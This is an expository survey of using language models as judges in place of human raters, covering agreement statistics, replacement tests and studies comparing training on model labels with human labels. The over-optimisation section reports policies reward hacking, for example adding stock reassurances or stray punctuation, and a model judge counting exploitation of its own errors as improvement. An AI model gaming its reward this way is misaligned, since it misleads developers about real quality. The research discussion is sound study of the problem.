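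Judges can agree with human annotators more often when they are given the correct answer. According to OwnYourAI's summary of *No Free Labels*, references written by people greatly improved this agreement. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports even better results on factual questions, where a judge with the correct answer in its prompt matched a human annotator 98.0 per cent of the time on questions with one answer and 99.3 per cent on questions with several.

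Giving the judge a reference answer works best when it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) also gave its judges reference answers, but asked them to mark each of 330 responses as correct, incomplete or incorrect. When a match between "correct" and "incomplete" counted as agreement, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the human annotator 84.4 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83.9 per cent. On strict matches, the figures fell to 54.2 and 68.7 per cent. This 14.5-point gap came from how often each judge confused correct and incomplete answers, which the looser rate does not count as disagreement.

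Giving the model judge reference answers addresses much of the objection, but someone has to write them, and hard questions require an expert. The developer still depends on human judgement, though one reference answer can be used to grade many systems.

### Items with more than one acceptable rating

The accuracy calculation assumed that every item has one correct verdict, but items often have no single correct verdict. A comment may be toxic if it is meant seriously and harmless if it is a joke between friends, and a rater who sees only the text may find both readings reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the rating form makes such a rater pick one.

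Suppose that 40 per cent of raters mark a comment as toxic and 60 per cent as not toxic. If they all hold firm views, 40 per cent think "toxic" is a reasonable rating. But perhaps 10 per cent are sure it is toxic, 30 per cent are sure it isn't, and the other 60 per cent accept both ratings and pick one at random. The recorded votes are the same, but now 70 per cent think "toxic" is reasonable. A moderator who wants to remove any comment that most people would accept as toxic would keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second.

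Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices aren't enough to identify which of these populations produced the votes unless raters have instructions for cases where more than one rating fits. This affects the choice of judge because people and models may settle such cases differently. A model that accepts the same ratings as people do, but chooses "not toxic" more often when it has to pick one, will have a lower agreement rate because of a difference that may not matter to the developer. Another model may match the forced choices closely while accepting different ratings.

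They tested eight commercial models on eleven rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest forced-choice agreement. When the models were instead ranked by how well their decisions about what to filter out matched people's, Mistral Small came first, up from seventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30 per cent worse. On some other tasks, both methods picked the same judge.

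The size of these effects is uncertain because the existing datasets recorded only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model which other ratings people would have accepted. They varied the chance that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had measured in the models. That range was wide, running from about 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries, depending on the model. People might fall outside it, and the method assumes that this chance is the same for every item within a task.

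Unlike some problems with model judges, this one is fairly easy to fix. A developer can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable, or let them tick every rating that fits. For data already collected with forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of rating on 100 items recovered most of the benefit. Raters do have to work harder, because they must consider each option instead of picking the first that seems right.

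### Whether the ratings measure the right thing

Agreement rates use human verdicts as the standard. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) questions whether those verdicts always deserve that role. Early studies of model judges mostly showed that the judges' scores correlated with human scores. In measurement theory, this is evidence of *convergent validity*, meaning that a new measure gives similar results to an accepted measure of the same thing. This evidence supports the judge only if the human ratings measure the intended quality.

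The SummEval ratings show how this can go wrong. Raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether the individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three later papers that used these ratings to check model judges. One judge's prompt included the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. Another defined fluency differently and used a scale from 1 to 3. The third gave no definition at all. A correlation between the model's scores and the human ones is hard to interpret when the model and the raters had different instructions.

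If the human ratings miss the intended quality, the agreement rate can mislead. A judge with high agreement has reproduced the raters' fault, and a judge with low agreement may be measuring the quality better than they did. In the empathy research described above, models matched experts better than crowdworkers did wherever the experts agreed with one another, so a developer who used crowdworkers as the standard might have rejected the better judge.

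This objection doesn't show that any particular set of ratings is invalid, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue from examples, without a new experiment. They still see good uses for model judges, such as sparing people from reading harmful material. Raters can also learn to measure what researchers want. An earlier summarisation project had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback, and reached the 77 per cent agreement reported above. Their researchers agreed about 95 per cent of the time on pairs they had discussed. That suggests many of the original disagreements were oversights that a second look could fix, though some researchers may have deferred to their colleagues.

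### What the rate does support

A rate of 70 to 85 per cent is good evidence that a judge's verdicts contain useful information, provided that neither verdict is much more common than the other. Otherwise it may mean very little. If people pass 90 per cent of a system's outputs, a judge that passes a random 90 per cent agrees with them 82 per cent of the time, like the raters in the earlier example who didn't read the responses. Its pass rate is unbiased, but its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are good. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any agreement rate from 50 per cent to just below 100, and that such a judge doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. Chance-corrected measures such as kappa, described earlier, would show that its agreement is no better than chance.

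The rate also limits how wrong a judge can be about a system. If agreement is 85 per cent on every system, the judge will rank two systems correctly when the true gap between them is more than 30 points, given enough items. At 70 per cent agreement, the gap must be more than 60 points. These guarantees are enough to catch a badly broken release, but not to choose between two good candidates.

Agreement is more useful for rejecting a judge than for approving one. The smallest PaLM 2 model in Lee and colleagues' comparison matched the human raters 62.7 per cent of the time. If those raters were right on 88.7 per cent of the high-confidence pairs, as estimated above, the model could have been right on at most the 62.7 per cent where it agreed with them plus the 11.3 per cent they got wrong. That total of 74 per cent is well below a single person's accuracy. By the same calculation, the largest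 model, which matched the raters 78.0 per cent of the time, could have been right on between 67 and 89 per cent of the pairs, so it might have been much worse than a person or about as good.

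## Testing whether a model can replace one human rater

No single agreement rate works as a pass mark for every task, because people also disagree with one another, to a degree that varies by task. A replacement test therefore measures people in the same way as the model, on the same items. The model passes if it does about as well as one more rater from the same pool. Using the same items also avoids the problem in Lee and colleagues' comparison, where the model's agreement rate came from clearer pairs than the human rate.

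### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of this kind. They recommend at least three raters and a sample of 50 to 100 items. The test has four steps:

1. Hold out one rater. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters whose label matches the held-out rater's, and the share whose label matches the model's. For numerical scores, use the typical distance from the others' scores instead.
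2. Find $\rho_{\text{model}}$, the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the held-out rater does. Then find $\rho_{\text{person}}$, the share on which the rater matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract a cost allowance, $\varepsilon$, from the rater's share, because model labels are cheaper. The model beats this rater if $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is significantly larger than $\rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$.
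4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose a model and a held-out rater are compared on how closely each matches the other raters on 100 items. The model is closer on 15, the rater is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 80 per cent and the rater's is 85 per cent. With an allowance of 20 points, the model's share must be significantly above 65 per cent. It is 15 points above, or about 2.5 standard errors, so the model beats the rater. With an allowance of 10 points, the threshold is 75 per cent. The model's share is only 5 points above that, less than one standard error, so the model does not beat the rater.

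A model can therefore "beat" a rater despite doing slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more and are more reliable. The argument from cost is reasonable, but the larger allowance lets a model fall further behind an expert than behind a crowdworker and still pass. The size of the allowance also has a large effect on the result. When they varied it for four models, almost every model failed on every dataset with an allowance below 0.05, and almost every model passed with one above 0.3.

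They tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the "over 80 per cent" agreement figure. Given only the instructions, GPT-4o beat none of the three expert raters there, even with the 20-point allowance. That result is weak evidence against the model because the items had about two raters each on average, so holding one out usually left a single person to compare with.

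The test can also pass a model that has learned nothing about the items. In SummEval, the experts' majority score for consistency was 5 for 89 per cent of the summaries. A model that always answered 5 would tie with the held-out rater on most items and pass. Mistral 7B, the only model that gave 5 about as often as people did, passed on consistency even though its scores across the whole dataset correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels, so that each label counts equally.

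### Replacing single labels instead of people

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) measures the agreement of the whole group. Its Statistical Turing Test puts the model in each rater's place in turn and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure described earlier. The model passes if alpha stays about the same. It passed on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, a dataset of fact-checked political claims (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result means the data were insufficient to show that the model was similar to people, not that it differed from them. A model that makes the group more consistent can also fail, because the test looks for changes in both directions.

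Both tests require the same people to label many of the items. Crowdworkers often label only a few, and many datasets don't record who gave each label. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements. Their test, AltRA-Test, replaces single labels, so it needs three human labels for each item but no record of who gave them.

Each round starts with a random sample of the items, drawn with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. The procedure then picks three human labels for each item and makes a copy in which the model's label replaces one of them. Alpha is $R_h$ for the human labels and $R_m$ for the mixed ones, and the adjusted gap is

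$$G = R_m - R_h + 0.1(1-R_h)$$

The last term is the allowance, which is 10 per cent of the existing disagreement among people. Omar and colleagues run 300 rounds, and the model passes if $G$ is above zero in at least 95 per cent of them. With $k$ labels per item instead of three, the 0.1 becomes $0.3/k$, because the effect of replacing one label shrinks as $k$ grows.

On SummEval, for example, alpha among people was 0.60. Their disagreement was therefore 0.40 and the allowance 0.04, so alpha had to stay above 0.56. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65 and passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lowered it to 0.58, which was within the allowance on average, but the model failed because $G$ fell below zero in too many rounds.

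The allowance of a 10 per cent rise in the panel's disagreement lets the model disagree with people 15 per cent more often than they disagree with one another, because only two of the three pairs of labels include the model. This assumes that the model uses each label as often as people do. When two people agree on 80 per cent of two-way choices, the model therefore needs to agree with them on just over 77 per cent. If all errors are independent, as in the previous section's calculation, a person is then right 88.7 per cent of the time and a model at the limit 84.9 per cent, so the model makes about a third more errors. A model exactly at the limit would rarely pass, but one that agreed with people slightly more often would pass, given enough items.

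Omar and colleagues also tested their method on simulated raters, for whom they knew the correct labels. With 200 items and four possible labels, models that were more accurate than the raters passed 98 per cent of the time, and less accurate models passed about 1 per cent of the time. The more accurate models passed 88 per cent of the time with 100 items, and 82 per cent with 200 items but only two possible labels. A developer who wants to replace two-way preference labels should therefore collect a larger sample.

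### Where models passed and failed

Omar and colleagues then ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets, covering text, images, audio and video. They tested each model only on the formats it accepts, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. Of these, 71 (35 per cent) passed with the default prompt, which told the model to reason step by step, and 95 (47 per cent) passed with each model's best prompt. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of up to five prompts on the same items gives a borderline model several chances to pass.

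These runs used 300 items, but about 100 were often enough. Models that passed with 300 needed a minimum of about 115 on average. Each item needs three human labels, so 115 items still require at least 345.

The result depended mainly on the task. These are four of the datasets, with results for the default prompt:

| Dataset | What raters judged | Alpha among people | Alpha with one model label | Models that passed |
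| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEBaB | Star rating of a restaurant review | 0.72 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 11 of 11 |
| Persuasion | Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0 of 11 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | Quality of an image caption | 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.85 | 0 of 10 |
| Loneliness | Intensity of loneliness in a text | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.61 | 0 of 11 |

Every model failed both on Loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly, and on Persuasion, where they often disagreed, so human agreement alone doesn't explain the pattern. But high agreement makes the test stricter. On Flickr8k-Expert the allowance was only 0.013, so lowering alpha from 0.87 to 0.85 was enough for Gemini 3.7 Flash to fail.

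The failures on Loneliness were much larger, perhaps partly because the raters shared a way of using the five-point scale that the written guidelines didn't convey. Adding five examples to GPT-5.6 Terra's prompt raised the mixed alpha from 0.32 to 0.59, still far too low.

CIFAR-10H allows a rare check on whether models that pass the test are accurate, because its images have original labels that can serve as correct answers. People sorted these small images into ten categories, and the average rater was right 94 per cent of the time. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Of the 9 that were at least as accurate as the average rater, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

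This is a good result, but most of the 45 cases were easy to decide. In 33 of them, the model's label lowered alpha from 0.88 to 0.84 or less, a much larger drop than the 0.012 allowed. Only the 12 cases that used Gemini models were close to human agreement. Image classification also has correct answers, unlike many of the tasks developers give to model judges.

When a task has no correct answers, two replacement tests can disagree with no way to tell which is right. Nine of the datasets also met the requirements of the older Alternative Annotator Test, and it gave the same result as AltRA-Test for 68 of 94 pairs. On EPIC, a dataset of ironic and non-ironic text, 9 of the 11 models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. On DICES-350, which contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, 4 passed AltRA-Test and 9 passed the older test. A developer could therefore get the result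 they prefer by choosing the test after seeing both results.

### When people barely agree

Both tests compare the model with whatever raters the developer has hired. If those raters are careless, a model that is only slightly more careful can pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit this by deliberately choosing weak raters, and they recommend always reporting how well the raters agree with one another. For developers with one trusted expert, they also suggest a version that compares how well the model and non-experts match the expert's labels, though weak non-experts would make the model look good there too.

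Agreement can also be low because people's tastes differ, and this is common in the preference data that developers use to compare models. Omar and colleagues included five datasets in which people compared two generated outputs. Alpha was 0.12 for images and for web pages, 0.04 for videos, 0.01 for synthetic voices, and 0.28 for MultiPref, which records how strongly people preferred one of two responses. If both verdicts are equally common, an alpha of 0.12 means that two people agree 56 per cent of the time.

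When human alpha is below 0.1, even random labels can pass the test. Replacing one of three human labels with a random one leaves real agreement in only one of the three pairs, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. If human alpha is 0.30, it drops by 0.20, far more than the allowed 0.07. If it is 0.06, it drops by 0.04, which is within the allowed 0.094. In simulations, a model that labelled at random passed in 62 to 92 per cent of runs when human alpha was below 0.05, in 6 to 12 per cent when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in none when it was between 0.1 and 0.2.

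Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. They say that when alpha is near zero, replacing a person is justified on cost but won't change much. That is true when a model replaces one label in three, but a developer who replaced every label could lose a real preference.

Suppose that 55 per cent of people prefer voice A to voice B on any sentence, and that raters hear the two in random order. Two raters would agree only 50.5 per cent of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.01, the same as in the dataset of synthetic voices. A thousand human votes would still put A ahead about 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for a thousand random labels. Labels with very low agreement on single items can therefore still be useful in bulk, and a test that replaces one label at a time can't detect the information lost when random labels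 replace them all.

### Majority and minority views

The model's label raised alpha in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt. The model may have been more reliable than a typical rater in these cases, but it may also have given the majority label more often. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority label. Such a model matches the remaining raters at least as well as the held-out rater does on every item, so it can get a perfect score without ever giving a minority label.

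Omar and colleagues tested how this affects AltRA-Test by simulating ten raters in two groups, each group with its own correct answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when it made more errors than the people in that group. When one group was much larger, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it matched that group's correct answers more often than its members did. The difference shrank as the groups became closer in size.

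This is acceptable if the developer wants one label per item that most people would accept. It is a problem in tasks such as detecting hate speech. Calderon and colleagues note that the only rater who sees the offence often belongs to an under-represented group. They suggest giving more weight to raters from such groups, or to items that a single rater flagged, but someone has to decide how much.

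Omar and colleagues offer a version of the test that runs separately within each group of raters, using only that group's labels. They applied it to DICES-350, whose 123 raters fall into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Of the four models that had passed with the whole pool, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters and in two other groups.

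These failures are suggestive, but all were narrow. With 13 tests, a model is also more likely to fail at least one by chance. Latinx raters had the highest agreement of any group, with an alpha of 0.25, so the allowance was smallest for them. The method also needs at least three labels per item from every group, and about 100 such items, which makes it expensive for small groups.

If the raters' group membership is unknown, a developer can use the equivalence version instead. It requires that alpha not rise or fall by more than the allowance, so a model that makes the labels too uniform fails, as it can in the Statistical Turing Test. This version is useful when researchers want to preserve the variation in people's answers, but it requires many more items. In simulations with an allowance of 12.5 per cent, a model exactly as accurate as the raters passed only 36 per cent of the time with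 200 items and 52 per cent with 300. Models with clearly different error rates passed less than 5 per cent of the time.

A failure could therefore mean that the model is worse than people, that it is better, or that the sample is too small. A pass doesn't guarantee that the model represents minority views. The test measures how much the labels vary, and random errors could produce as much variation as real disagreement.

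### Errors that people and the model share

Like agreement rates, these tests miss mistakes that the raters and the model share. A more accurate model could also fail them because it disagrees with the raters when they are wrong.

Omar and colleagues simulated a mild form of the problem by giving each item one tempting wrong label, which raters chose in at least half of their errors. When the model had the same tendency, AltRA-Test still worked well, and less accurate models passed only 2 per cent of the time. When only the human raters had it, the share of more accurate models that passed fell to 91 per cent.

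Those figures are probably too reassuring. In the simulation, people and the model tended to choose the same wrong label, but they made errors on the same items only by chance. A real judge trained on human labels may tend to be wrong on the same items as the raters. Finding such errors requires a standard that doesn't come from the same raters, such as the original labels for CIFAR-10H.

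## Training on model labels in place of human labels

A model that passes a replacement test gives verdicts much like a person's, but the test doesn't measure how training on those verdicts affects a policy. To measure that, researchers have to train two policies. They take a set of prompts with two responses to each, and have both human raters and a model judge label every pair. They then train a reward model on each set of labels and a policy on each reward model, using the same starting model and training settings. New human raters then compare the two policies without knowing which is which.

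The result is the swap difference defined earlier, provided the two sides differ in nothing else, such as the starting model or the instructions to raters. The project that introduced RLAIF had a different aim and changed several things at once.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels on harmfulness. In the first stage, an already helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each answer using one of 16 written principles and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

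In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a feedback model used a randomly chosen principle to pick the less harmful one. The researchers used the feedback model's probabilities as labels, so a close call could be recorded as 60–40 instead of as a clear preference. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels.

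That comparison doesn't isolate the value of human labels. The new assistant's reward model still learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, alongside 182,831 model comparisons of harmlessness. The assistant's policy also started from the model fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the human-label policy started from a pretrained model.

The human harmlessness labels were also out of date. They came from an earlier project that asked crowdworkers only which response was more harmless, and many of the labels favoured evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer responses that engaged with the request and explained any objection. The assistant trained on human labels had therefore learned to prefer evasive replies that the new evaluation penalised, and labels collected under the new instructions might have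 closed some of the gap. One advantage of a model judge is that a developer can change the principles and relabel everything without hiring anyone.

### The experiment by Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues released the first version of their direct comparison in 2023. The study covers three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. The human labels came from existing datasets, with 92,000 comparisons for summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of reply. The policies and reward models were versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2 Large.

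The judge labelled each pair of summaries as follows:

1. It read a definition of a good summary, the post and both summaries, and explained which summary was better.
2. It read its own explanation and answered "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability of each answer instead of a single choice.
3. It repeated the process with the summaries in the opposite order, and the researchers averaged the two results.

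The last step matters because PaLM 2 Large favoured the same position both times on 18 per cent of pairs, and in 94 per cent of those cases it was the first position. PaLM 2 Extra-Small favoured the same position both times on 56 per cent of pairs.

For each task, the researchers trained both reward models on the same pairs and used the same reinforcement learning settings. For summaries, however, the two reward models started from different checkpoints, because each source of labels worked better with a different one. A model judge also helped choose the final version of every policy, which could slightly favour the policies trained on model labels. The model labels also depended partly on human input, because the researchers had used human-labelled pairs to choose the judge's prompt.

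Three human raters assessed each test item. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the responses without ties. The baseline in this table is the supervised model that each policy started from. The adjusted figures are estimates of the win rate if both responses had been the same length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
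| Model labels against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Model labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

For harmless dialogue, raters marked 64 per cent of the baseline's responses as harmless, compared with 76 per cent for the policy trained on human labels and 88 per cent for the one trained on model labels.

Adjusting for length removed more than half of the gain on summaries, whether the policy was trained on human or model labels. The adjustment is rough because it relies on a simple regression, but it suggests that both policies had mainly learned to write longer summaries, which could easily make the two sources of labels look equal.

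### Non-significant is not the same as equal

Lee and colleagues describe model and human labels as comparable because the differences on summaries and helpful dialogue were not statistically significant. But a small experiment can miss a large difference, so a non-significant result supports equality only if the confidence interval for the difference is narrow.

The main comparison on summaries favoured human labels over model labels by 2 points. The paper gives a total of about 2,000 test items but no number for each task, so any confidence interval for a single task is an estimate. In another comparison on summaries, the difference between win rates of 68 and 71 per cent had a p-value of 0.07, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the main comparison used a similar sample, the 95 per cent interval for its 2-point difference runs from about −1 to +5.

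That interval may be too narrow. If the test treated the three ratings of each item as independent when they largely repeated each other, the interval could be as wide as −4 to +8 points. Human labels alone gained 23 points over an even split with the baseline. Model labels would have missed about a fifth of that gain at the top of the narrower interval, and about a third at the top of the wider one.

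An equivalence test would address this. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter, say 5 points, and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. The usual version uses a 90 per cent interval, which here would run from about −1 to just under +5 if the ratings are treated as independent, so the policies would narrowly pass. If the three ratings counted as one, the interval would run from about −3 to +7 and the policies would fail. Lee and colleagues did not report such a test.

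The direct comparison between the two summarisation policies is better evidence. By the same estimate, the 50 per cent win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 to 4.5 points, which rules out a large difference in either direction.

None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs, and the paper reports only one policy for each set of labels in the main comparison. Apparently the same recipe for model labels scored 71 per cent against the baseline in one evaluation and 67 per cent in another. That difference may come from the training run or the raters, and it is twice the gap between human and model labels.

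### Does higher agreement produce a better policy?

The 78 per cent agreement discussed earlier came from a detailed prompt that asked the judge to reason first. A shorter prompt gave 76.1 per cent. Lee and colleagues trained a summarisation policy on the labels from each prompt, and human raters preferred the policy trained on the detailed prompt's labels 59 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after adjusting for length.

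This looks like a large effect for a 1.9-point difference in agreement, and Lee and colleagues warn against generalising from two policies. Their other results suggest that agreement explains the effect poorly. This table adds a policy trained on labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The third column shows how often each reward model predicted held-out human choices.

| Source of labels | Agreement with human labels | Reward model accuracy | Win rate against baseline |
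| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra-Small judge, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% |
| Large judge, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
| Large judge, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% and 71% |
| Human raters | – | 79.3% | 73% |

The labels with the lowest agreement produced a policy with a higher win rate than the labels with 76.1 per cent agreement. Some of this difference may be noise, since the win rates came from separate evaluations. Asking for reasoning may also have improved the labels in a way that agreement did not measure. A developer who ranked the three sets of model labels by agreement, or by the accuracy of the reward model, would have got the order of the policies wrong.

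How the researchers used the judge also mattered more than the source of the labels. In one variant, they replaced the reward model with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which scored each response from 1 to 10 during training. The policy's win rate against the baseline was 74 per cent, compared with 68 per cent when a reward model learned from the same judge's labels. This may be partly because direct scoring avoids a reward model that goes out of date as the policy changes.

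### What the human labels were worth

A substitution experiment measures the particular set of human labels it replaces. The summary labels were fairly good, because Stiennon and colleagues had trained their raters and checked their work. The dialogue labels came from Anthropic's earlier project. Annotators agreed on only about 63 per cent of that dataset, according to *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*.

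If errors are independent, the accuracy formula from earlier implies that 63 per cent agreement means each person is right about 75 per cent of the time. PaLM 2 Large matched the human harmlessness labels 72.1 per cent of the time, so it would have been right on about 93 per cent of pairs. Errors in the human labels could then explain why model labels produced the more harmless policy. But the same calculation puts the judge at about 87 per cent on helpfulness, still well above a person, and the two policies were about equally helpful. Either the errors are not independent or label accuracy does not fully explain the results.

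The outdated preference for evasive replies is less likely to explain the harmlessness result. Lee and colleagues' raters only had to mark a response as harmless or harmful, and a refusal to engage would normally count as harmless. More consistent human labels might have narrowed the 12-point gap or reversed it. The result supports replacing that dataset's human labels with a strong judge's, but it doesn't show that people can't label harmlessness well.

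The choice of judge matters just as much. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation*, five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters relabelled the same dialogue data and agreed with the original labels 47 to 51 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. The paper also examined PRISM, the dataset that records who gave each rating. Preferred and rejected responses formed distinguishable groups inside pretrained models, but the distinction was much weaker or absent after standard alignment training. The researchers take this as a sign that aligned models make poor judges for people with less mainstream preferences.

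### Differences between tasks

A policy's overall win rate can rise while it gets worse at some tasks. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to label responses to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts, then trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on the labels. Human evaluators compared the trained policy's responses with the starting model's on 240 prompts in 12 categories. They also marked whether each response was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and actually helpful.

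The new policy won 58.13 per cent of the comparisons, but the share of satisfactory responses fell from 62.92 to 58.33 per cent. The winning responses were often more detailed versions of answers that were already satisfactory. The extra detail also introduced mistakes. For example, the policy added an inaccurate explanation to a line of classical poetry that the starting model had quoted correctly.

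| Task | Accuracy of ChatGPT's labels | Satisfactory before training | Satisfactory after training | Win rate against starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions | 78% | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 60% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Maths | 56% | 25% | 25% | 57.5% |
| Summaries | 57% | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Reasoning | 57% | 40% | 30% | 52.5% |

The last two tasks share one accuracy figure, which covers a mixed group. Each category had only 20 test prompts, so one response moves a category's satisfaction rate by 5 points. The overall fall was 11 responses out of 240, which could be chance. But the average score on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding also fell, from 47.26 to 39.42, so some loss of ability was probably real.

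The fix was to give ChatGPT the correct answers to maths and multiple-choice questions. It first checked which responses were right, then compared the reasoning of the correct ones. Label accuracy rose to at least 80 per cent on both tasks, and the overall share of satisfactory responses rose to 65 per cent. That share reached 75 per cent on multiple choice but stayed at 25 per cent on maths, despite the much better labels.

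Li and colleagues had no policy trained on human labels, so they didn't measure a swap difference. But their results show that a win rate can hide a loss of correctness. Lee and colleagues' rankings of helpful dialogue could have missed a similar loss, whether the labels came from humans or a model.

### A comparison that human labels won

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a system that imitates human feedback so researchers can test training methods cheaply. To check the system, they collected human labels on responses to 10,000 instructions, then trained some policies on those labels and others on simulated ones. All the policies started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and crowdworkers compared their responses to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

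| Training labels | Win rate against Davinci003 |
| --- | --- |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters, with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

Training on human labels produced a gain of 11 points, and training on GPT-4's labels produced a gain of 6. GPT-4 had agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another (65 per cent against 66 per cent), yet replacing human labels with GPT-4's lost nearly half of the improvement. With 805 instructions per policy, the 5-point difference has an interval from about 0 to 10, so it is only just distinguishable from zero.

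The test probably also favoured the human labels. The same pool of 16 crowdworkers seems to have supplied the training labels and judged the results, so a policy trained on those labels could score better by learning the workers' tastes, including a preference for longer answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the human labels came from older datasets, so the raters who judged the policies were probably different people.

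The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. An advantage of 3 or 4 points for human labels lies within both intervals for the swap difference, although the opponents and tasks were different. Lee and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67 at 2023 prices, so the same budget would buy about 11 times as many GPT-4 labels. Neither experiment tested whether the extra labels would have made up for any advantage of human labels.

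### Over-optimisation

During training, a policy's responses at first improve as its reward score rises. Eventually the score keeps rising while quality falls, because the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy finds a specific trick. For example, after too much training, Bai and colleagues' assistant began adding stock reassurances to most of its answers to provocative prompts. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on human labels and those trained on model labels both added stray full stops and spaces to summaries, which the researchers removed before the human evaluation.

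Dubois and colleagues compared over-optimisation under different labels by measuring policies' win rates as their reward scores rose. The win rate rose and then fell with human labels and human evaluation, and also with the noisy simulated raters. It didn't fall when one GPT-4 prompt both supplied the training labels and judged the results.

Their explanation is that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which leaves the policy more errors to exploit. The human raters were far less consistent than GPT-4, scoring 0.35 against its 0.10 on a measure of how often one label differed from the majority of three. Consistency could be a real advantage of model labels, but this test can't show that, because GPT-4 was also the evaluator and would count any exploitation of its own mistakes as an improvement. Human raters evaluated the policy trained on GPT-4's labels at only one point in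 training, so they would have missed a later fall in quality.

In the ChatGPT experiment, people judged the policy at three stages of training. Its win rate against the starting model rose from 51.5 per cent early in training to 58.1 per cent in the middle, then fell to 54.4 per cent late on. The share of satisfactory responses fell from 62.5 to 58.3 and then 54.6 per cent while the reward kept rising, so consistent model labels did not prevent over-optimisation.

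The 2025 survey *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and of AI feedback as biased but not very noisy. If that's right, human labels benefit more than AI labels from a larger dataset, because extra labels average out noise but not persistent bias.

With newer judges too, higher accuracy on a fixed test set does not always lead to better policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some reasoned before each verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons.

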